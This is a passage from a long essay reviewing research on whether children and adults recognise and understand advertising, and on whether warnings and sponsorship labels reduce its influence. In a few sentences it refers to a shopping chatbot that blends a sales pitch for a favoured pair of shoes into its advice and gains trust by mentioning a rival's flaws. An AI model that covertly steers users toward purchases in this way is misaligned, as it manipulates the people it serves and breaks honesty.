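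Rozendaal, Buijzen and Valkenburg's *Do children's cognitive advertising defenses reduce their desire for advertised products?* (2009), a further article from the survey, describes the questions more fully. Children sat at school computers in groups of four to six, wearing headphones, and watched three commercials and three program extracts of 20 to 30 seconds each. After each clip they answered "Is this a commercial?" After each commercial they also said whether it wanted them to buy the product, which measured their understanding of selling intent, and whether it wanted them to like the product, which measured their understanding of persuasive intent.

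On average, the children correctly identified 5.5 of the 6 clips. They said yes to the buying question for 2.47 of the 3 commercials and to the liking question for 1.88, which is not far above the 1.5 expected from guessing. The correct answer to both questions was always yes, so a child who said yes to everything would have scored 3 on each. Unlike the recognition test, in which half the clips were programs, the questions about intent had no safeguard against this. Some children may have agreed out of politeness, but that can't fully explain the results, because they would then have scored as high on the liking question as on the buying question.

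The children's answers were also inconsistent. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer similar questions, and researchers usually look for a value of at least 0.7. Here it was 0.60 for selling intent and 0.54 for persuasive intent. Many children evidently thought that one commercial was meant to make them like its product and another was not. They may have been guessing, or they may have had an idea of persuasion that they could apply only to some commercials.

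In the 2009 article, Rozendaal and colleagues also report that understanding of selling intent grew from age 8 on, while understanding of persuasive intent rose noticeably only at about 10. Moses and Baldwin's account would predict that order. But Moses also thought that children might begin to grasp persuasive intent between 4 and 6. The Dutch 8-year-olds were still unsure of it, even though the researchers had supplied the commercial, the question and the possible answers.

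*Children's understanding of advertisers' persuasive tactics* reports a survey of 34 advertisers of children's products about what they hoped to achieve with six common tactics, including humor, celebrities, free gifts and repetition. The researchers then asked 209 children aged 8 to 12 and 96 adults what the tactics were for, and judged their answers against the advertisers' aims. Children's understanding rose steadily between 8 and 12. Using the advertisers' answers as the standard is sensible because the researchers don't have to guess what each tactic is meant to do.

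Few of these studies follow children into their teens. In *Advertising and Young People's Critical Reasoning Abilities*, Packer, Croker and colleagues (2022) systematically reviewed experiments with people aged 6 to 17. They noted that restrictions on food advertising often stop at 12, on the assumption that adolescents can look after themselves. They concluded that even adolescents did not appear to have fully developed the ability to reason critically about advertising.

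### Questions, pictures and guesses

Many psychologists suspected that open questions were unfair to small children, who may know things they can't put into words. In 1980 Donohue, Henke and Donohue instead showed children a cereal commercial and asked them to point to the picture of what the character wanted them to do. One picture showed a shopping scene and the other showed a child watching television. Three-quarters of the two- and three-year-olds pointed to the shopping scene, as did nearly all the six-year-olds. On this evidence, children understand advertising by the age of two or three.

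Ali gives reasons to doubt the result of the two-picture experiment. Nobody had checked whether children just liked the shopping scene better. Only the shopping scene contained the cereal box from the commercial, so a toddler who had just seen the box on television could match the two without thinking about anyone's intentions. Macklin repeated the experiment in 1985 and got much the same result with two pictures, but children did far worse when she offered more. In 1987 she let preschoolers walk to a play shop, a play kitchen or a play hot dog stand.

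Ballard-Campbell had already fixed the problem with the box in 1983, in a thesis that later researchers almost never cited. All of his photographs showed the advertised toy: a mother and child buying it, a child playing with it, and a child watching it on television. He also asked the children to explain the purpose of advertising in words. About a tenth of the four-year-olds, a third of the six-year-olds and four-fifths of the eight-year-olds chose the shopping photograph. When they answered in words, fewer than a tenth, a fifth and three-quarters showed that they understood. With the toy in every photograph, children did only slightly better by pointing than by talking.

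The most discussed recent evidence for using pictures in interviews comes from Owen, Auty and colleagues (2007), *Children's understanding of advertising*. They asked 136 children aged 7 and 10 what advertising was for, then showed them drawings of possible reasons. Far more children showed that they understood its purpose with the drawings than without, and the 7-year-olds improved more. The researchers concluded that 7-year-olds implicitly understand persuasive intent but can't articulate it.

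Ali reports that 19 percent of the seven-year-olds showed in words that they understood advertising. When shown four drawings, 60 percent pointed to the one of a child shaking a piggy bank and saying that he wants to buy the product. But the children could point to as many drawings as they liked, and Ali estimates that they chose about two each. A child picking two at random would include the piggy bank half the time.

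| Study | What the child chose from | Chose the answer that counted | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donohue and colleagues, 1980 | 2 pictures | about 75% at ages 2 to 3 | 50% |
| Ballard-Campbell, 1983 | 3 photographs | about 10% at 4, 33% at 6, 80% at 8 | 33% |
| Macklin, 1985 | 4 pictures | 12% of preschoolers | 25% |
| Macklin, 1987 | 3 play areas | 40% at age 5 | 33% |
| Bijmolt and colleagues, 1998 | 3 pictures, of which 2 counted | 69% at ages 5 to 8 | 67% |
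| Owen and colleagues, 2007 | 4 drawings, about 2 choices each | 60% at age 7 | about 50% |

Once guessing is taken into account, only Ballard-Campbell's eight-year-olds and Donohue's toddlers did much better than chance, and the toddlers had the cereal box to help them. Ali's argument against Owen and colleagues is weaker than the one against Donohue. A child who thinks commercials both inform people and sell to them is right to point to two drawings, so pointing to two need not be guessing. It would help to know how often the children pointed to each of the other three drawings. Even a child who chose the piggy bank for the right reason has shown only an understanding of selling intent, because the drawing shows someone who wants to buy. Carter and colleagues would not have counted that as understanding persuasive intent.

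Ali then ran experiments with children aged 4 to 9 in Britain and Indonesia, adding a control group that earlier work had lacked. Some children watched a commercial, while the control group watched part of a program. All of them then looked at five dollhouse models, including a shop, a kitchen and a garden, and pointed to where they thought the clip wanted a doll to go. If children chose the shop only because it was the most attractive model, those who had seen the program would choose it too. Ali found no sign that the youngest children understood what advertisements were for, and concluded that children come to understand this at about 7 or 8, as the interviews had indicated. The control group makes this stronger evidence than the earlier picture studies. But the question is an odd one for a four-year-old, and the kitchen is a reasonable choice after a food commercial.

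Pine and Veasey (2003), in *Conceptualising and assessing young children's knowledge of television advertising within a framework*, objected to the search for an age at which children understand advertising. They told 73 children aged 4 to 10 about a new teacher who would choose one child to look after a baby rabbit, and asked each child what they would tell the teacher about themselves. Only 8 of the 30 youngest said something good about themselves, such as "I am a good helper". Most said nothing or something irrelevant, for example that they had two brothers. Of the 26 children aged 8 to 10, 20 promoted themselves. But when the researchers described a girl who had told the teacher she was very good at looking after things, all 30 of the youngest thought she would be chosen.

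Pine and Veasey took this as implicit knowledge of how self-promotion works, which they thought was close to knowing that advertisers mention only the good points. In a similar task, the children pointed to a smiling, neutral or sad face to show how likely a character in a commercial would be to make each of several statements about cereals. Pine and Veasey concluded that some implicit understanding exists from age 4, and that researchers should study children's "ways of knowing" instead of looking for an "age of knowing". The rabbit story only partly supports their conclusion, because a four-year-old may expect the careful girl to get the rabbit simply because careful people should look after rabbits, without noticing that she chose her words to influence the teacher. The only children who doubted that she would succeed were four of the oldest.

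The same child could get a different result from nearly every one of these methods. Suppose an eight-year-old girl watches a commercial for a plastic horse and immediately recognizes it as a commercial. Asked what a commercial is, she says that it shows you new toys, which Ward and Wackman would grade as medium. Asked whether this commercial is meant to make her buy the horse, she says yes and passes the Dutch test of selling intent. She points to the piggy bank, so Owen and colleagues would credit her with an implicit understanding of persuasion. In a discussion group in Perth, she says that the company wants people to buy horses, and Carter and colleagues would record that she understands selling intent but not persuasive intent. Depending on the method, she would be judged to have understood advertising for some time or to need several more years.

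Governments that restrict advertising to children still have to choose an age cutoff. Sweden banned television advertising aimed at children under 12, and Pine and Veasey trace the choice of age to research by Bjurström from 1994, even though other researchers had found that many children understand selling well before that age. A legislator could defend a cutoff of 8 if the concern is whether children understand selling intent, but would have trouble defending even 12 on Carter's figures if the concern is persuasive intent.

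All these methods also prompt the child to think about the commercial's purpose. A researcher who asks whether a commercial is meant to get someone to buy the product has already identified it as a commercial and hinted that it may have a purpose. A correct answer is good evidence that the child has the concept, but no evidence that the child would think of it unprompted while watching television at home. A wrong answer is less informative, since the child may lack the concept, find the question confusing, or be unable to put the answer into words.

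### Advertising without a commercial break

Nearly all of this research used television commercials, which are among the easiest advertisements to recognize. To test whether children recognize advertisements without television's cues, Ali, Blades, Oates and Blumberg (2009) made up web pages, some of which contained advertisements. The 27 advertisements were for invented products and were modeled on those from real children's sites. The children looked at printed copies of the pages and pointed to anything they thought was an advertisement.

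Blades and colleagues report that six-year-olds found just over a quarter of the advertisements on web pages, eight-year-olds about half and ten-year-olds about three-quarters. Prices helped the older children. Results in Indonesia were very similar to those in Britain, even though the Indonesian children had less experience of the web. Children did much worse on web pages than they do on television, where five-year-olds identify most commercials correctly. A web page has no voiceover, jingle or separator, and an advertisement stays beside the other content for as long as the child looks.

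Adults who looked at the same pages found all 27 advertisements and never pointed to anything else. The researchers needed this result before they could test children, because it confirmed that the advertisements looked like advertisements. Adults often miss online advertisements that look like news articles, so the perfect score doesn't mean that they can spot every advertisement online.

The advertisements in that study were separate images, but in other formats the promotion is part of the entertainment. Owen, Lewis and colleagues (2013) examined whether children understand such formats as well as they understand television commercials. They interviewed 134 British children aged 6 to 7 and 9 to 10, using both open questions and prompts. The interviews covered television commercials, products placed in films and computer games, licensed products, program sponsorship and advergames, which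 are games that a company makes to promote its brand. The children understood television commercials significantly better than the other formats. They had most difficulty with brands placed inside films and games, where a branded product may appear only as something a character is drinking.

Dutch-language research found a similar gap with newer formats. *Is reclame kinderspel?* (2020) compared how children aged 7 to 12 responded to television commercials, online banners, advergames and native advertisements, which imitate the content around them. The children had more trouble recognizing and understanding online advertising than traditional advertising, although they understood banners well. A banner is a box with a product in it, so it may be the online format most like a commercial.

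In a 2019 study described by Packer and colleagues, An showed 556 South Korean children aged 7 to 11 still pictures of an advergame full of ice cream, sandwiches and drinks from a national coffee chain. Second and third graders were less likely than fourth and fifth graders to recognize it as advertising. The children probably had a better chance of noticing than children absorbed in playing the game, because they were looking at still pictures while a researcher asked about them.

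Children may recognize advertising in such formats without realizing that it is meant to sell them something. In *Disclosing Influencer Marketing on YouTube to Children*, researchers asked children about a sponsored video that featured a brand of fish sticks. On a six-point scale, the children averaged 4.11, close to "Yes, maybe", on whether the video contained advertising or had a sponsor. They averaged 3.08, close to "No, maybe", on whether someone had made it to get people to buy the fish sticks. One of the three questions behind the second average was whether the video was supposed to make them spend their own pocket money on fish sticks, which a child could reasonably doubt.

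Blades and colleagues found the opposite problem in China, where they tested groups of 7-, 9- and 11-year-olds with web pages on a screen. They first checked that each child could name a television advertisement. The 7-year-olds found only about half of the advertisements on the pages. The 9-year-olds found most of them, but even some 11-year-olds missed a few. In a separate part of the study, many of the same 7-year-olds and all of the older children could explain that advertisements in general are there to get people to buy things.

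Children learn to recognize television commercials several years before they understand what commercials are for. But children who could already explain the purpose of advertising failed to recognize advertisements on the web pages. Blades and colleagues concluded that the order of development seen with television does not carry over to other media.

The researchers also asked everyone why they had picked each image. The youngest children mostly said that they were guessing, that they liked the picture or that they had seen it before, which was impossible because the researchers had invented it. Nearly half of the 9- and 11-year-olds' reasons were of the same kind. Adults usually gave several reasons for each image, mostly about its wording, its persuasive character or how it stood out from the rest of the page. The buyer in the online shoe shop can go by wording and persuasive character,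 but the pitch for the favored pair doesn't stand out because the chatbot puts it in the same paragraph as its answer.

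## Studies of whether understanding advertising reduces its influence

Much of the concern about when children understand advertising assumes that a child who knows what a commercial is for can resist it. Rozendaal and colleagues call this the cognitive defense view, and it underlies both restrictions on advertising to children under a certain age and school lessons about advertising. In 2009 there was little evidence for this view, though it is plausible that a child who realizes a company chose what the commercial shows might argue back or stop paying attention. Some researchers had studied what children understand and others how advertising affects them, but few had studied both together. Robertson and Rossiter found in 1974 that children who understood advertising's intent wanted the products less, but two later studies found no relation.

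The assumption that understanding advertising reduces its influence is hard to test. If two eight-year-old girls watch a commercial for a plastic horse, and the one who understands it wants the horse less afterward, her understanding may have protected her, or she may never have cared for horses. To find out, a researcher would need to know how much each girl would have wanted the horse without the commercial, and then compare the commercial's effect on each. Many studies only compare how much children want or like the product afterward.

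### Whether older children are harder to persuade

Children understand advertising better as they get older, so if understanding protects them, advertising should affect teenagers less than it affects young children. In *Does advertising literacy mediate the effects of advertising on children?*, Livingstone and Helsper (2006) reviewed research on advertising and food choice and concluded that teenagers, though more literate about media, did not appear to be less affected.

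Livingstone and Helsper draw on a dual-process model of persuasion to argue that different kinds of persuasion work at different ages because advertising literacy changes with age. A five-year-old might want a cereal because a bear in ski goggles likes it. A fourteen-year-old might find the bear silly but believe an advertisement that gives reasons why a sports drink improves stamina. If they are right, learning about advertising makes some appeals less effective but leaves people open to others.

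In *The Effects of Food Marketing on Children's Preferences*, Chernin (2008) tested whether age changes the effect of food commercials in an experiment with 133 children aged 5 to 11. The commercials increased preference for the advertised products equally among younger and older children, but more among boys than girls. With so few children, the experiment could easily have missed a modest age difference, though it would probably have detected one as large as the difference between boys and girls.

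Other experiments have had mixed results. Packer and colleagues describe one by Te'eni-Harari, who showed commercials for products with the invented brand name Zozo to 252 Israeli children aged 4 to 15. Older children liked the brand less. Because the brand was invented, no child had an opinion of it beforehand. But every child saw a commercial, so the older ones may just have been harder to please rather than less influenced by the advertising.

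Age is also an unreliable measure of understanding. In a 2020 Dutch study that Packer and colleagues include, 406 teenagers watched a well-known YouTuber's Fanta-sponsored video. Among those who saw no sponsorship notice, 12- to 14-year-olds were more likely than 15- and 16-year-olds to recognize the video as advertising. Teenagers also have more money than small children, care more about what their friends think, and see advertisements designed for their age group. Understanding could therefore help them resist advertising while these other changes make them easier to persuade.

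These findings weaken the case for laws that assume thirteen-year-olds can protect themselves from advertising, regardless of why they can't. To learn whether understanding advertising itself reduces its influence, researchers have to measure that understanding.

### A survey that measured understanding

Rozendaal and colleagues surveyed 296 Dutch children aged 8 to 12. They tested the children's understanding of commercials and asked how often the children watched six popular television programs that had many commercials around them. The children also said how often they had wanted toys, food, computer games and four other kinds of product when they saw them advertised.

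Children who watched more of these programs reported wanting advertised products more often. The correlation was 0.32, so viewing accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in desire. If understanding advertising protects children, this correlation should be weaker among those who understand it better.

Neither recognizing commercials nor understanding selling intent made a difference to the relationship between viewing commercials and wanting the advertised products. From age 10 on, this relationship was weaker among children who understood persuasive intent than among those who didn't, while among younger children it was stronger for those who understood it.

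The researchers suggest that children under 10 use all their mental capacity to follow a commercial and have none left to criticize it. Those who already know a lot about advertising can follow it more easily, and because they don't yet argue with it, it affects them more.

This explanation is ingenious, but the result it explains is fragile. The researchers tested three kinds of understanding, each on its own and in combination with age, and only one of the six tests was statistically significant, and only barely. Even if understanding made no difference, there would be roughly a one in four chance that at least one of six independent tests would be significant.

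The children also scored little better than guessing on persuasive intent, and some younger ones may have said yes to whatever the researchers asked. These children would have seemed to understand persuasive intent, watch a lot of television and want many products. A few of them could produce a correlation between viewing and wanting among those who appeared to understand advertising.

A survey also can't show that the commercials made children want things. Children who love toys may choose programs with toy commercials. Children who see more commercials also have more occasions to want something "when they saw it advertised", even if each commercial affects them no more than it affects other children. And parents who explain advertising may also limit television and refuse to buy things. The researchers accounted for how often parents talked about advertising, and found that children whose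 parents talked about it more wanted slightly less. But they could not account for every difference between families, and they recommended an experiment that controls which advertising children see.

### What the experiments add

Packer and colleagues reviewed 38 articles, published from 2010 on, that reported experiments of this kind. Most were about unhealthy food, and some were about e-cigarettes. The reviewers combined the results of nine studies that compared attitudes after advertising with attitudes after no advertising or a neutral advertisement. On average, advertising improved attitudes toward the brand or product by a standardized mean difference of 0.40 (95 percent confidence interval 0.15 to 0.64). If attitudes follow a bell curve, this means that about two-thirds of the young people who saw the advertising liked the product more than the average person who didn't.

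The results varied a great deal, and an estimated 91 percent of the variation among studies (the I² statistic) reflected real differences between them rather than chance. The figure of 0.40 is therefore an average of very different effects, and a new advertisement could have a much larger effect or none.

Packer and colleagues also compared digital advertising, such as advergames, with television and print. Young people understood the digital formats less well, but the two kinds of advertising had almost the same average effect, 0.35 and 0.36. If understanding protected people, the digital formats should have had a larger effect. This is only weak evidence against protection, because the formats differ in many other ways and the estimate for digital advertising is very imprecise.

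The 0.40 measures how much advertising changes attitudes, not whether understanding advertising reduces that change. Packer and colleagues concluded that understanding does not protect young people, but they based this on seven studies that they could only summarize in words. In five, greater understanding did not make attitudes toward the product less favorable, while the other two gave some evidence that it did. The reviewers had some concerns about bias in six of the seven.

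The five-to-two split among the studies is less decisive than it may look, because a study can easily fail to detect protection that exists. Suppose an advertisement improves the attitudes of children who don't understand it by 0.4 standard deviations, and understanding cuts this effect in half. If half the children in a study understood advertising, and half of each group saw the advertisement, a researcher would need about 3,100 children to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Even if understanding removed the effect completely, the researcher would need nearly 800.

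Most of the studies in the review were far smaller. Hudders and Cauberghe (2018), Waiguny and colleagues (2014) and van Berlo and colleagues (2020) found no sign that understanding advertising reduced its influence. Verhellen and colleagues (2014) found some sign that it did, as did Tarabashkina, Quester and colleagues (2018) in *When persuasive intent and product's healthiness make a difference for young consumers*.

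| Study | Participants | Advertising | Did those who understood more like the product less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hudders and Cauberghe | 180 Belgian children aged 7 to 12 | A commercial for a Wii game console during a film excerpt | No |
| Waiguny and colleagues | 149 Austrian children aged 7 to 10 | A cereal advergame, played for 10 minutes | No |
| Van Berlo and colleagues | 98 Dutch teenagers aged 13 to 18 | A pizza advergame, played for 4 minutes | No |
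| Verhellen and colleagues | 125 Belgian children aged 11 to 14 | A television commercial, film trailer or advergame for popsicles | Yes |
| Tarabashkina and colleagues | 175 Australian children aged 7 to 13 | A cookie advertisement that popped up three times during a web search | Yes, if they also thought the cookie less healthy |

Of the seven studies, Packer and colleagues rated only van Berlo's as having a low risk of bias. But teenagers who played its branded game liked the brand no more than those who played the same game without a brand. Because the game had no measurable effect on attitudes, there was little influence for an understanding of advertising to reduce.

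In Hudders and Cauberghe's study, only 1 percent of the 7- to 9-year-olds and 12 percent of the 10- to 12-year-olds understood persuasive intent. With so few, the study could hardly show whether that understanding reduces advertising's influence.

Waiguny's result is more informative, because the cereal game did improve children's beliefs about the cereal. Children who knew more about persuasion were generally better at identifying the game as commercial, but they lost this advantage when they were absorbed in the game. This fits the theories that children fail to use what they know while they are enjoying themselves.

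The studies that found protection also have weaknesses. In Verhellen's experiment, children without persuasion knowledge developed a more positive attitude toward the popsicle brand than children who had it. But attitudes did not differ significantly between the groups that saw different advertising. The advertising may have improved some children's attitudes and worsened others', or children who know about persuasion may be less excited about popsicles.

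Tarabashkina and colleagues found that children were less keen on an advertised cookie when they both understood that the advertisement was trying to influence them and rated the cookie as less healthy. Children who thought it was healthy and did not believe that anyone was trying to influence them were more willing to eat it. Perhaps recognizing persuasion helps mainly when a person has some other reason to say no. A child who thinks the cookie is good for them can know that the company wants to sell it and see nothing wrong with that. Because every child saw the advertisement, the study doesn't show how much the advertisement changed anyone's mind, and health-conscious children might have turned down the cookie without seeing it.

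These experiments don't establish that understanding is useless. They do leave a policy that relies on children's understanding without much evidence behind it.

### Knowledge, dislike and self-control

Most of these studies measured what children knew about advertising, not whether they thought of it while watching (activation). Hoek, Rozendaal and colleagues (2020), in *Inhibitory control moderates the relation between advertising literacy activation and advertising susceptibility*, summarize earlier research on activation, most of which found that children who activated their conceptual literacy more were more susceptible to the advertising. Results for attitudinal literacy were more consistent, and showed that children who responded with more dislike or distrust were less susceptible.

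Thinking about an advertiser's purpose seems unlikely to make children want the product more. A simpler explanation for the link is that prominent branding makes an advertisement both easier to recognize and more effective. In a 2014 experiment by Rifon and colleagues, which Packer and colleagues include, 376 American children played or watched an advergame for a cereal called Honey O's. Building the brand into the game, instead of showing it in the background, increased the children's persuasion knowledge and their expectation that the cereal would taste good. Across such a group, knowledge and liking would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

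The findings on dislike may also simply reflect children's annoyance with a commercial, which could lead them to give poor ratings to everything connected with it, including the product. In that case, their dislike of advertising would not have protected them.

Asking children about a commercial's purpose can prompt them to think of it, so Hoek and colleagues measured whether commercials activated children's knowledge of advertising without asking such questions. Their 48 participants, aged 10 to 13, watched commercials for toys, food and sneakers in one session and clips from a children's news program in another, a week apart. After each session, they sorted words such as "buy" and "discount" into advertising or news as quickly as they could. If a child sorted the advertising words faster after the commercials than after the news, the researchers inferred that the commercials had activated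 the child's knowledge. They used negative words such as "boring" and "lies" to measure the activation of critical attitudes.

To measure desire, the researchers had the children pull a joystick toward themselves or push it away in response to images from the clips, because people tend to be quicker to pull things they want toward them. The researchers also asked the children directly whether they liked and wanted the products. A further task measured inhibitory control by having the children press a button when they heard one tone and hold back when they heard another.

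On the joystick task, children whose knowledge or critical attitudes were more active generally showed a stronger pull toward the products. Among children with better inhibitory control, however, more activation went with a tendency to push the products away. Hoek and colleagues conclude that children need a "stop-and-think" response, holding back their first positive reaction long enough to use what they know. Neither activation nor inhibitory control made a difference to children's answers to ordinary questions about wanting the products.

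The idea fits Moses and Baldwin's theory well, but this experiment gives it only slight support. The children held back correctly on 96 percent of the trials that required it, which is one or two mistakes in 40. The difference between "high" and "low" inhibitory control was therefore often a single mistake. The commercials also had almost no average effect on either measure of desire, so the study is mostly about differences between individual children, and 48 children is a small sample for that.

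Hoek and colleagues discuss a 2019 study by Lapierre that found nearly the opposite. Children with better executive functions were less susceptible to advertising overall, but these functions did not change how much the children's knowledge helped them. Lapierre relied on parents' reports and measured stored knowledge, so the two studies may have tested different things. Self-control probably helps children deal with advertising, but the evidence doesn't yet show that it does so by letting them use their knowledge.

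### Lessons about advertising

Rozendaal and colleagues cite five studies, published between 1980 and 2003, in which education about advertising improved children's cognitive defenses. Based on their own survey, they doubted that such improvements would necessarily help children resist advertising, and they called for experiments to test whether the lessons work.

Lessons produce gains in knowledge more easily than any other result, because a test of knowledge resembles the lesson. To show that lessons protect children, researchers would have to teach some classes and not others, then, a few weeks later, show real advertising to some of the children in each group and measure what all of them want. The delay is needed because a child who has spent the morning learning advertisers' tricks still has them in mind, but may not while watching cartoons a month later.

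Packer and colleagues argue that reducing young people's exposure to advertising is likely to be more effective than lessons or labels. But they excluded studies of lessons from their review, so they infer this from how children's existing understanding relates to their attitudes. A lesson might do more than raise a child's score on a test of understanding, such as give the child practice in stopping to ask who made a video and why. Packer and colleagues also note that the food industry often proposes media literacy programs as an alternative to stricter rules, and that industry funds one such program, Media Smart, in Britain. The industry's involvement is a reason to ask for good evidence that the lessons work, but it doesn't show that they fail.

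Hoek and colleagues recommend teaching children how to activate what they know about advertising and training their inhibitory control, possibly through mindfulness programs or software that adapts to each child. Practice in using knowledge is sensible to try, since many theories identify that as the difficulty. Building a curriculum around inhibitory control would be premature because the evidence comes from one small experiment.

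### Adults and the tactics they trust

Nearly all adults know that advertisers want to sell things and that advertising is biased, so research on adults can focus on what happens when they call that knowledge to mind. In *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace*, a meta-analysis of research on the persuasion knowledge model, Eisend and Tarrahi (2021) note that most studies support a version of the cognitive defense view. Persuasion knowledge generally leads people to cope more actively with a persuasion attempt and to think less favorably of what the marketer did, though the findings vary considerably.

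People can think less of a marketer and still be persuaded. A shopper may find a salesperson pushy, for example, and still buy the more expensive television. The shopper's low opinion would count as successful resistance in a study that measured only opinions.

How researchers remind people of their persuasion knowledge may also affect the results. Many tell participants that marketers try to manipulate people, which also gives participants a reason to be suspicious. In *Priming Skepticism*, Isaac and Grayson (2020) compared these one-sided reminders with balanced ones that mentioned both good and bad motives. Their three experiments, with more than 2,500 participants, found that the two kinds can affect skepticism differently. Some of the skepticism in earlier studies may therefore have come from the wording of the reminder rather than from what people already knew.

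Isaac and Grayson had already shown, in *Beyond Skepticism*, that persuasion knowledge can make people trust a seller more. Kellogg Insight's *How to Make Ads That Even Savvy Customers Trust* (2017), an article from Grayson's business school, describes their method. They first surveyed more than 400 consumers about 20 advertising and sales tactics. People thought well of some tactics, such as promising to match a competitor's price or offering a full refund, but poorly of others, such as saying a sale would last for a "limited time" only.

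In one of the experiments that followed, the researchers asked some participants to consider why a company might use a particular advertising approach, and others to think about what they look for in headphones. All of them then looked at an advertisement for headphones. Those who had thought about the company's approach liked the advertisement more than the others did when it quoted positive reviews from industry experts, but not when it used paid actors to praise the headphones.

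The people in this experiment responded according to the tactic, which is arguably how persuasion knowledge should work. Someone who becomes suspicious of every seller will turn down honest offers along with dishonest ones.

But the tactics Kellogg Insight describes are ones that consumers consider credible, and they are not necessarily fair. A company can quote the two experts who liked its headphones and leave out the five who didn't. Anyone who thinks about the tactic and concludes that expert reviews are trustworthy would be worse off for having thought about it. The buyer in the online shoe shop could make the same mistake. If the buyer asks why the chatbot mentions another pair's inconsistent sizing, they could reasonably answer that an honest adviser would mention it, and may trust the chatbot more.

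## Experiments with warnings and sponsorship labels in advertising

If people often know enough about advertising but fail to think of it in time, the obvious remedy is to remind them, as forewarnings and sponsorship labels are meant to do. These are easier for an industry to accept than a ban because they don't change the advertisement. They can only help if people notice them, understand them and then respond differently to the advertisement.

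### Two warnings about a Nutella commercial

Roedder's theory predicts that a reminder will help children between about 8 and 12, who can use what they know when prompted. Rozendaal, Buijs and van Reijmersdal (2016), in *Strengthening Children's Advertising Defenses*, tested this on 159 Dutch children aged 8 to 10. Each child watched part of *Spangas*, a popular series, followed by commercials for a bank, Nutella chocolate spread and toilet cleaner. The researchers asked only about the Nutella.

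Olec, a gray spotted monster the channel uses to separate programs from commercials, appeared before the commercial break. He gave some children a spoken and written warning, either that "commercials want you to like and buy their products" or that commercials "are not always fair, sometimes they tell things that are untrue". Half of the children who got a warning also saw a small picture of Olec with a red flag for three seconds during each commercial, as a reminder. A control group watched the same video with no warning.

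The children then answered questions on four-point scales. These are the groups' average scores, with higher numbers meaning more of each thing:

| | No warning | "Like and buy" | "Like and buy" plus flag | "Untrue" | "Untrue" plus flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepticism toward the commercial | 2.17 | 2.06 | 2.46 | 2.76 | 2.85 |
| Awareness of selling intent | 3.27 | 3.24 | 3.60 | 3.66 | 3.10 |
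| Awareness of persuasive intent | 2.67 | 3.25 | 2.98 | 3.07 | 2.69 |
| Desire for Nutella | 3.07 | 2.76 | 2.89 | 2.60 | 2.68 |

Only skepticism differed significantly between the groups. The warning about untruth raised it by more than half a point, while the warning about selling had no measurable effect. Adding the flag did not strengthen either warning. Perhaps the children hardly needed a warning about selling, since those who saw no warning already scored 3.27 out of 4 on knowledge about selling. Rozendaal and colleagues prefer the explanation that recalling this knowledge during an appealing commercial takes effort, while distrust takes very little.

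The evidence that this greater skepticism in turn reduced desire for the product is weaker than the study's abstract suggests. Desire for Nutella did not differ significantly across the five groups (*p* = 0.23). If none of the warnings had any effect, differences at least this large would still occur by chance about 23 percent of the time.

The benefit reported in the abstract is an indirect effect, which the researchers calculated by multiplying two estimates. The warning about untruth raised skepticism by 0.91 standard deviations, and each additional standard deviation of skepticism was associated with 0.26 standard deviations less desire. Multiplied, these give a reduction in desire of 0.24 standard deviations, with a 99 percent confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.53. The experiment is good evidence that the warning raised skepticism, because children were randomly assigned to receive it.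 It is much weaker evidence that skepticism lowered desire, because skepticism itself wasn't randomly assigned. For example, children who already dislike Nutella may be quicker to think its commercial is untrue. The researchers accounted for how often the children ate Nutella, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Another problem is that one of the skepticism questions asked whether the Nutella commercial "tells things that are untrue", almost the same words Olec had just used. Some of the skepticism the children reported may only show that they had listened to Olec.

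The warning looks more effective when all the children who heard that commercials can be untrue are compared with those who heard nothing. They wanted Nutella 0.46 standard deviations less, a statistically significant difference. A direct comparison like this can detect a difference that a test across five groups misses. But it was one of three such comparisons, and it would not meet the stricter 99 percent standard that the researchers used for the indirect effects to account for multiple comparisons. The warning may well have reduced desire, but a larger experiment is needed to find out.

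That experiment, like a study of lessons about advertising, would need a group that sees no commercial and another test some weeks later. A warning that commercials tell untruths also makes children doubt truthful commercials as well as untruthful ones. Like the one-sided reminders that Isaac and Grayson studied, it gives a reason to be suspicious along with the reminder.

### Labels on games and influencer videos

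A commercial break is a natural time for Olec to speak. Advergames and sponsored videos have no such break, and children need more help with these formats. In *Children's advertising literacy for advergames*, about three-quarters of the children who had no lessons about advertising did not recognize an advergame as advertising.

Notices inside such games have done little to change this. *Mitigating the effects of advergames on children* (2011) reports an experiment in which 112 children aged 8 to 11 played an advergame, some with an "ad break" that used pictures, sound or both. None of the breaks helped children see that the game was commercial or identify who was behind it. Yet children who got a break wanted the product less and remembered it less well. If they still didn't know that the game was advertising, recognizing it as advertising can hardly explain these effects, and the break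 may just have interrupted the fun.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Does a ‘protective’ message reduce the impact of an advergame* (Folkvord, Lupiáñez Villanueva and colleagues, 2017), 215 children in the Netherlands and 382 in Spain played a game that promoted either high-calorie snacks or nonfood products. In both countries, children who played the snack game consumed more calories, whether or not the game came with a "protective" message. The European Commission was considering such messages to inform players of a game's advertising intent, according to FoodNavigator's *Warning messages in kids' advergames may promote rather than protect* (2017). That headline goes further than the main result, which is that the message made no difference. Still, this is the strongest evidence against such messages, because the comparison with the nonfood game shows that the advertising worked, and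 the experiment measured what children ate rather than what they said they wanted.

Results for influencer videos are more mixed. In the Dutch experiment with the fish sticks, *Disclosing Influencer Marketing on YouTube to Children*, some children first saw a 10-second black screen stating in large white letters that the brand was paying the YouTuber to advertise. Of these children, 79 percent remembered seeing a text and 48 percent could say roughly what was in it. Those who could describe it scored 5.13 on a six-point scale of advertising recognition, compared with 3.55 for children whose video had no label. They also scored higher on understanding the selling intent, at 3.92 compared with 2.66. Children who had the label but couldn't recall it did not differ significantly from those without it.

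The researchers concluded that a label works if children notice and remember it. But an attentive child, or one who already knows about sponsorship, is more likely to remember the label and to recognize the advertising, so comparing all the children who were shown the label with all those who weren't is safer. Averaged this way, the published scores are about 4.6 with the label and 3.6 without it for recognizing advertising, and 3.4 and 2.7 for understanding selling intent, so the label did help children understand the video. It did not significantly change how much they wanted fish sticks. Among children who felt close to the YouTuber, even understanding the selling intent didn't lower their opinion of the brand.

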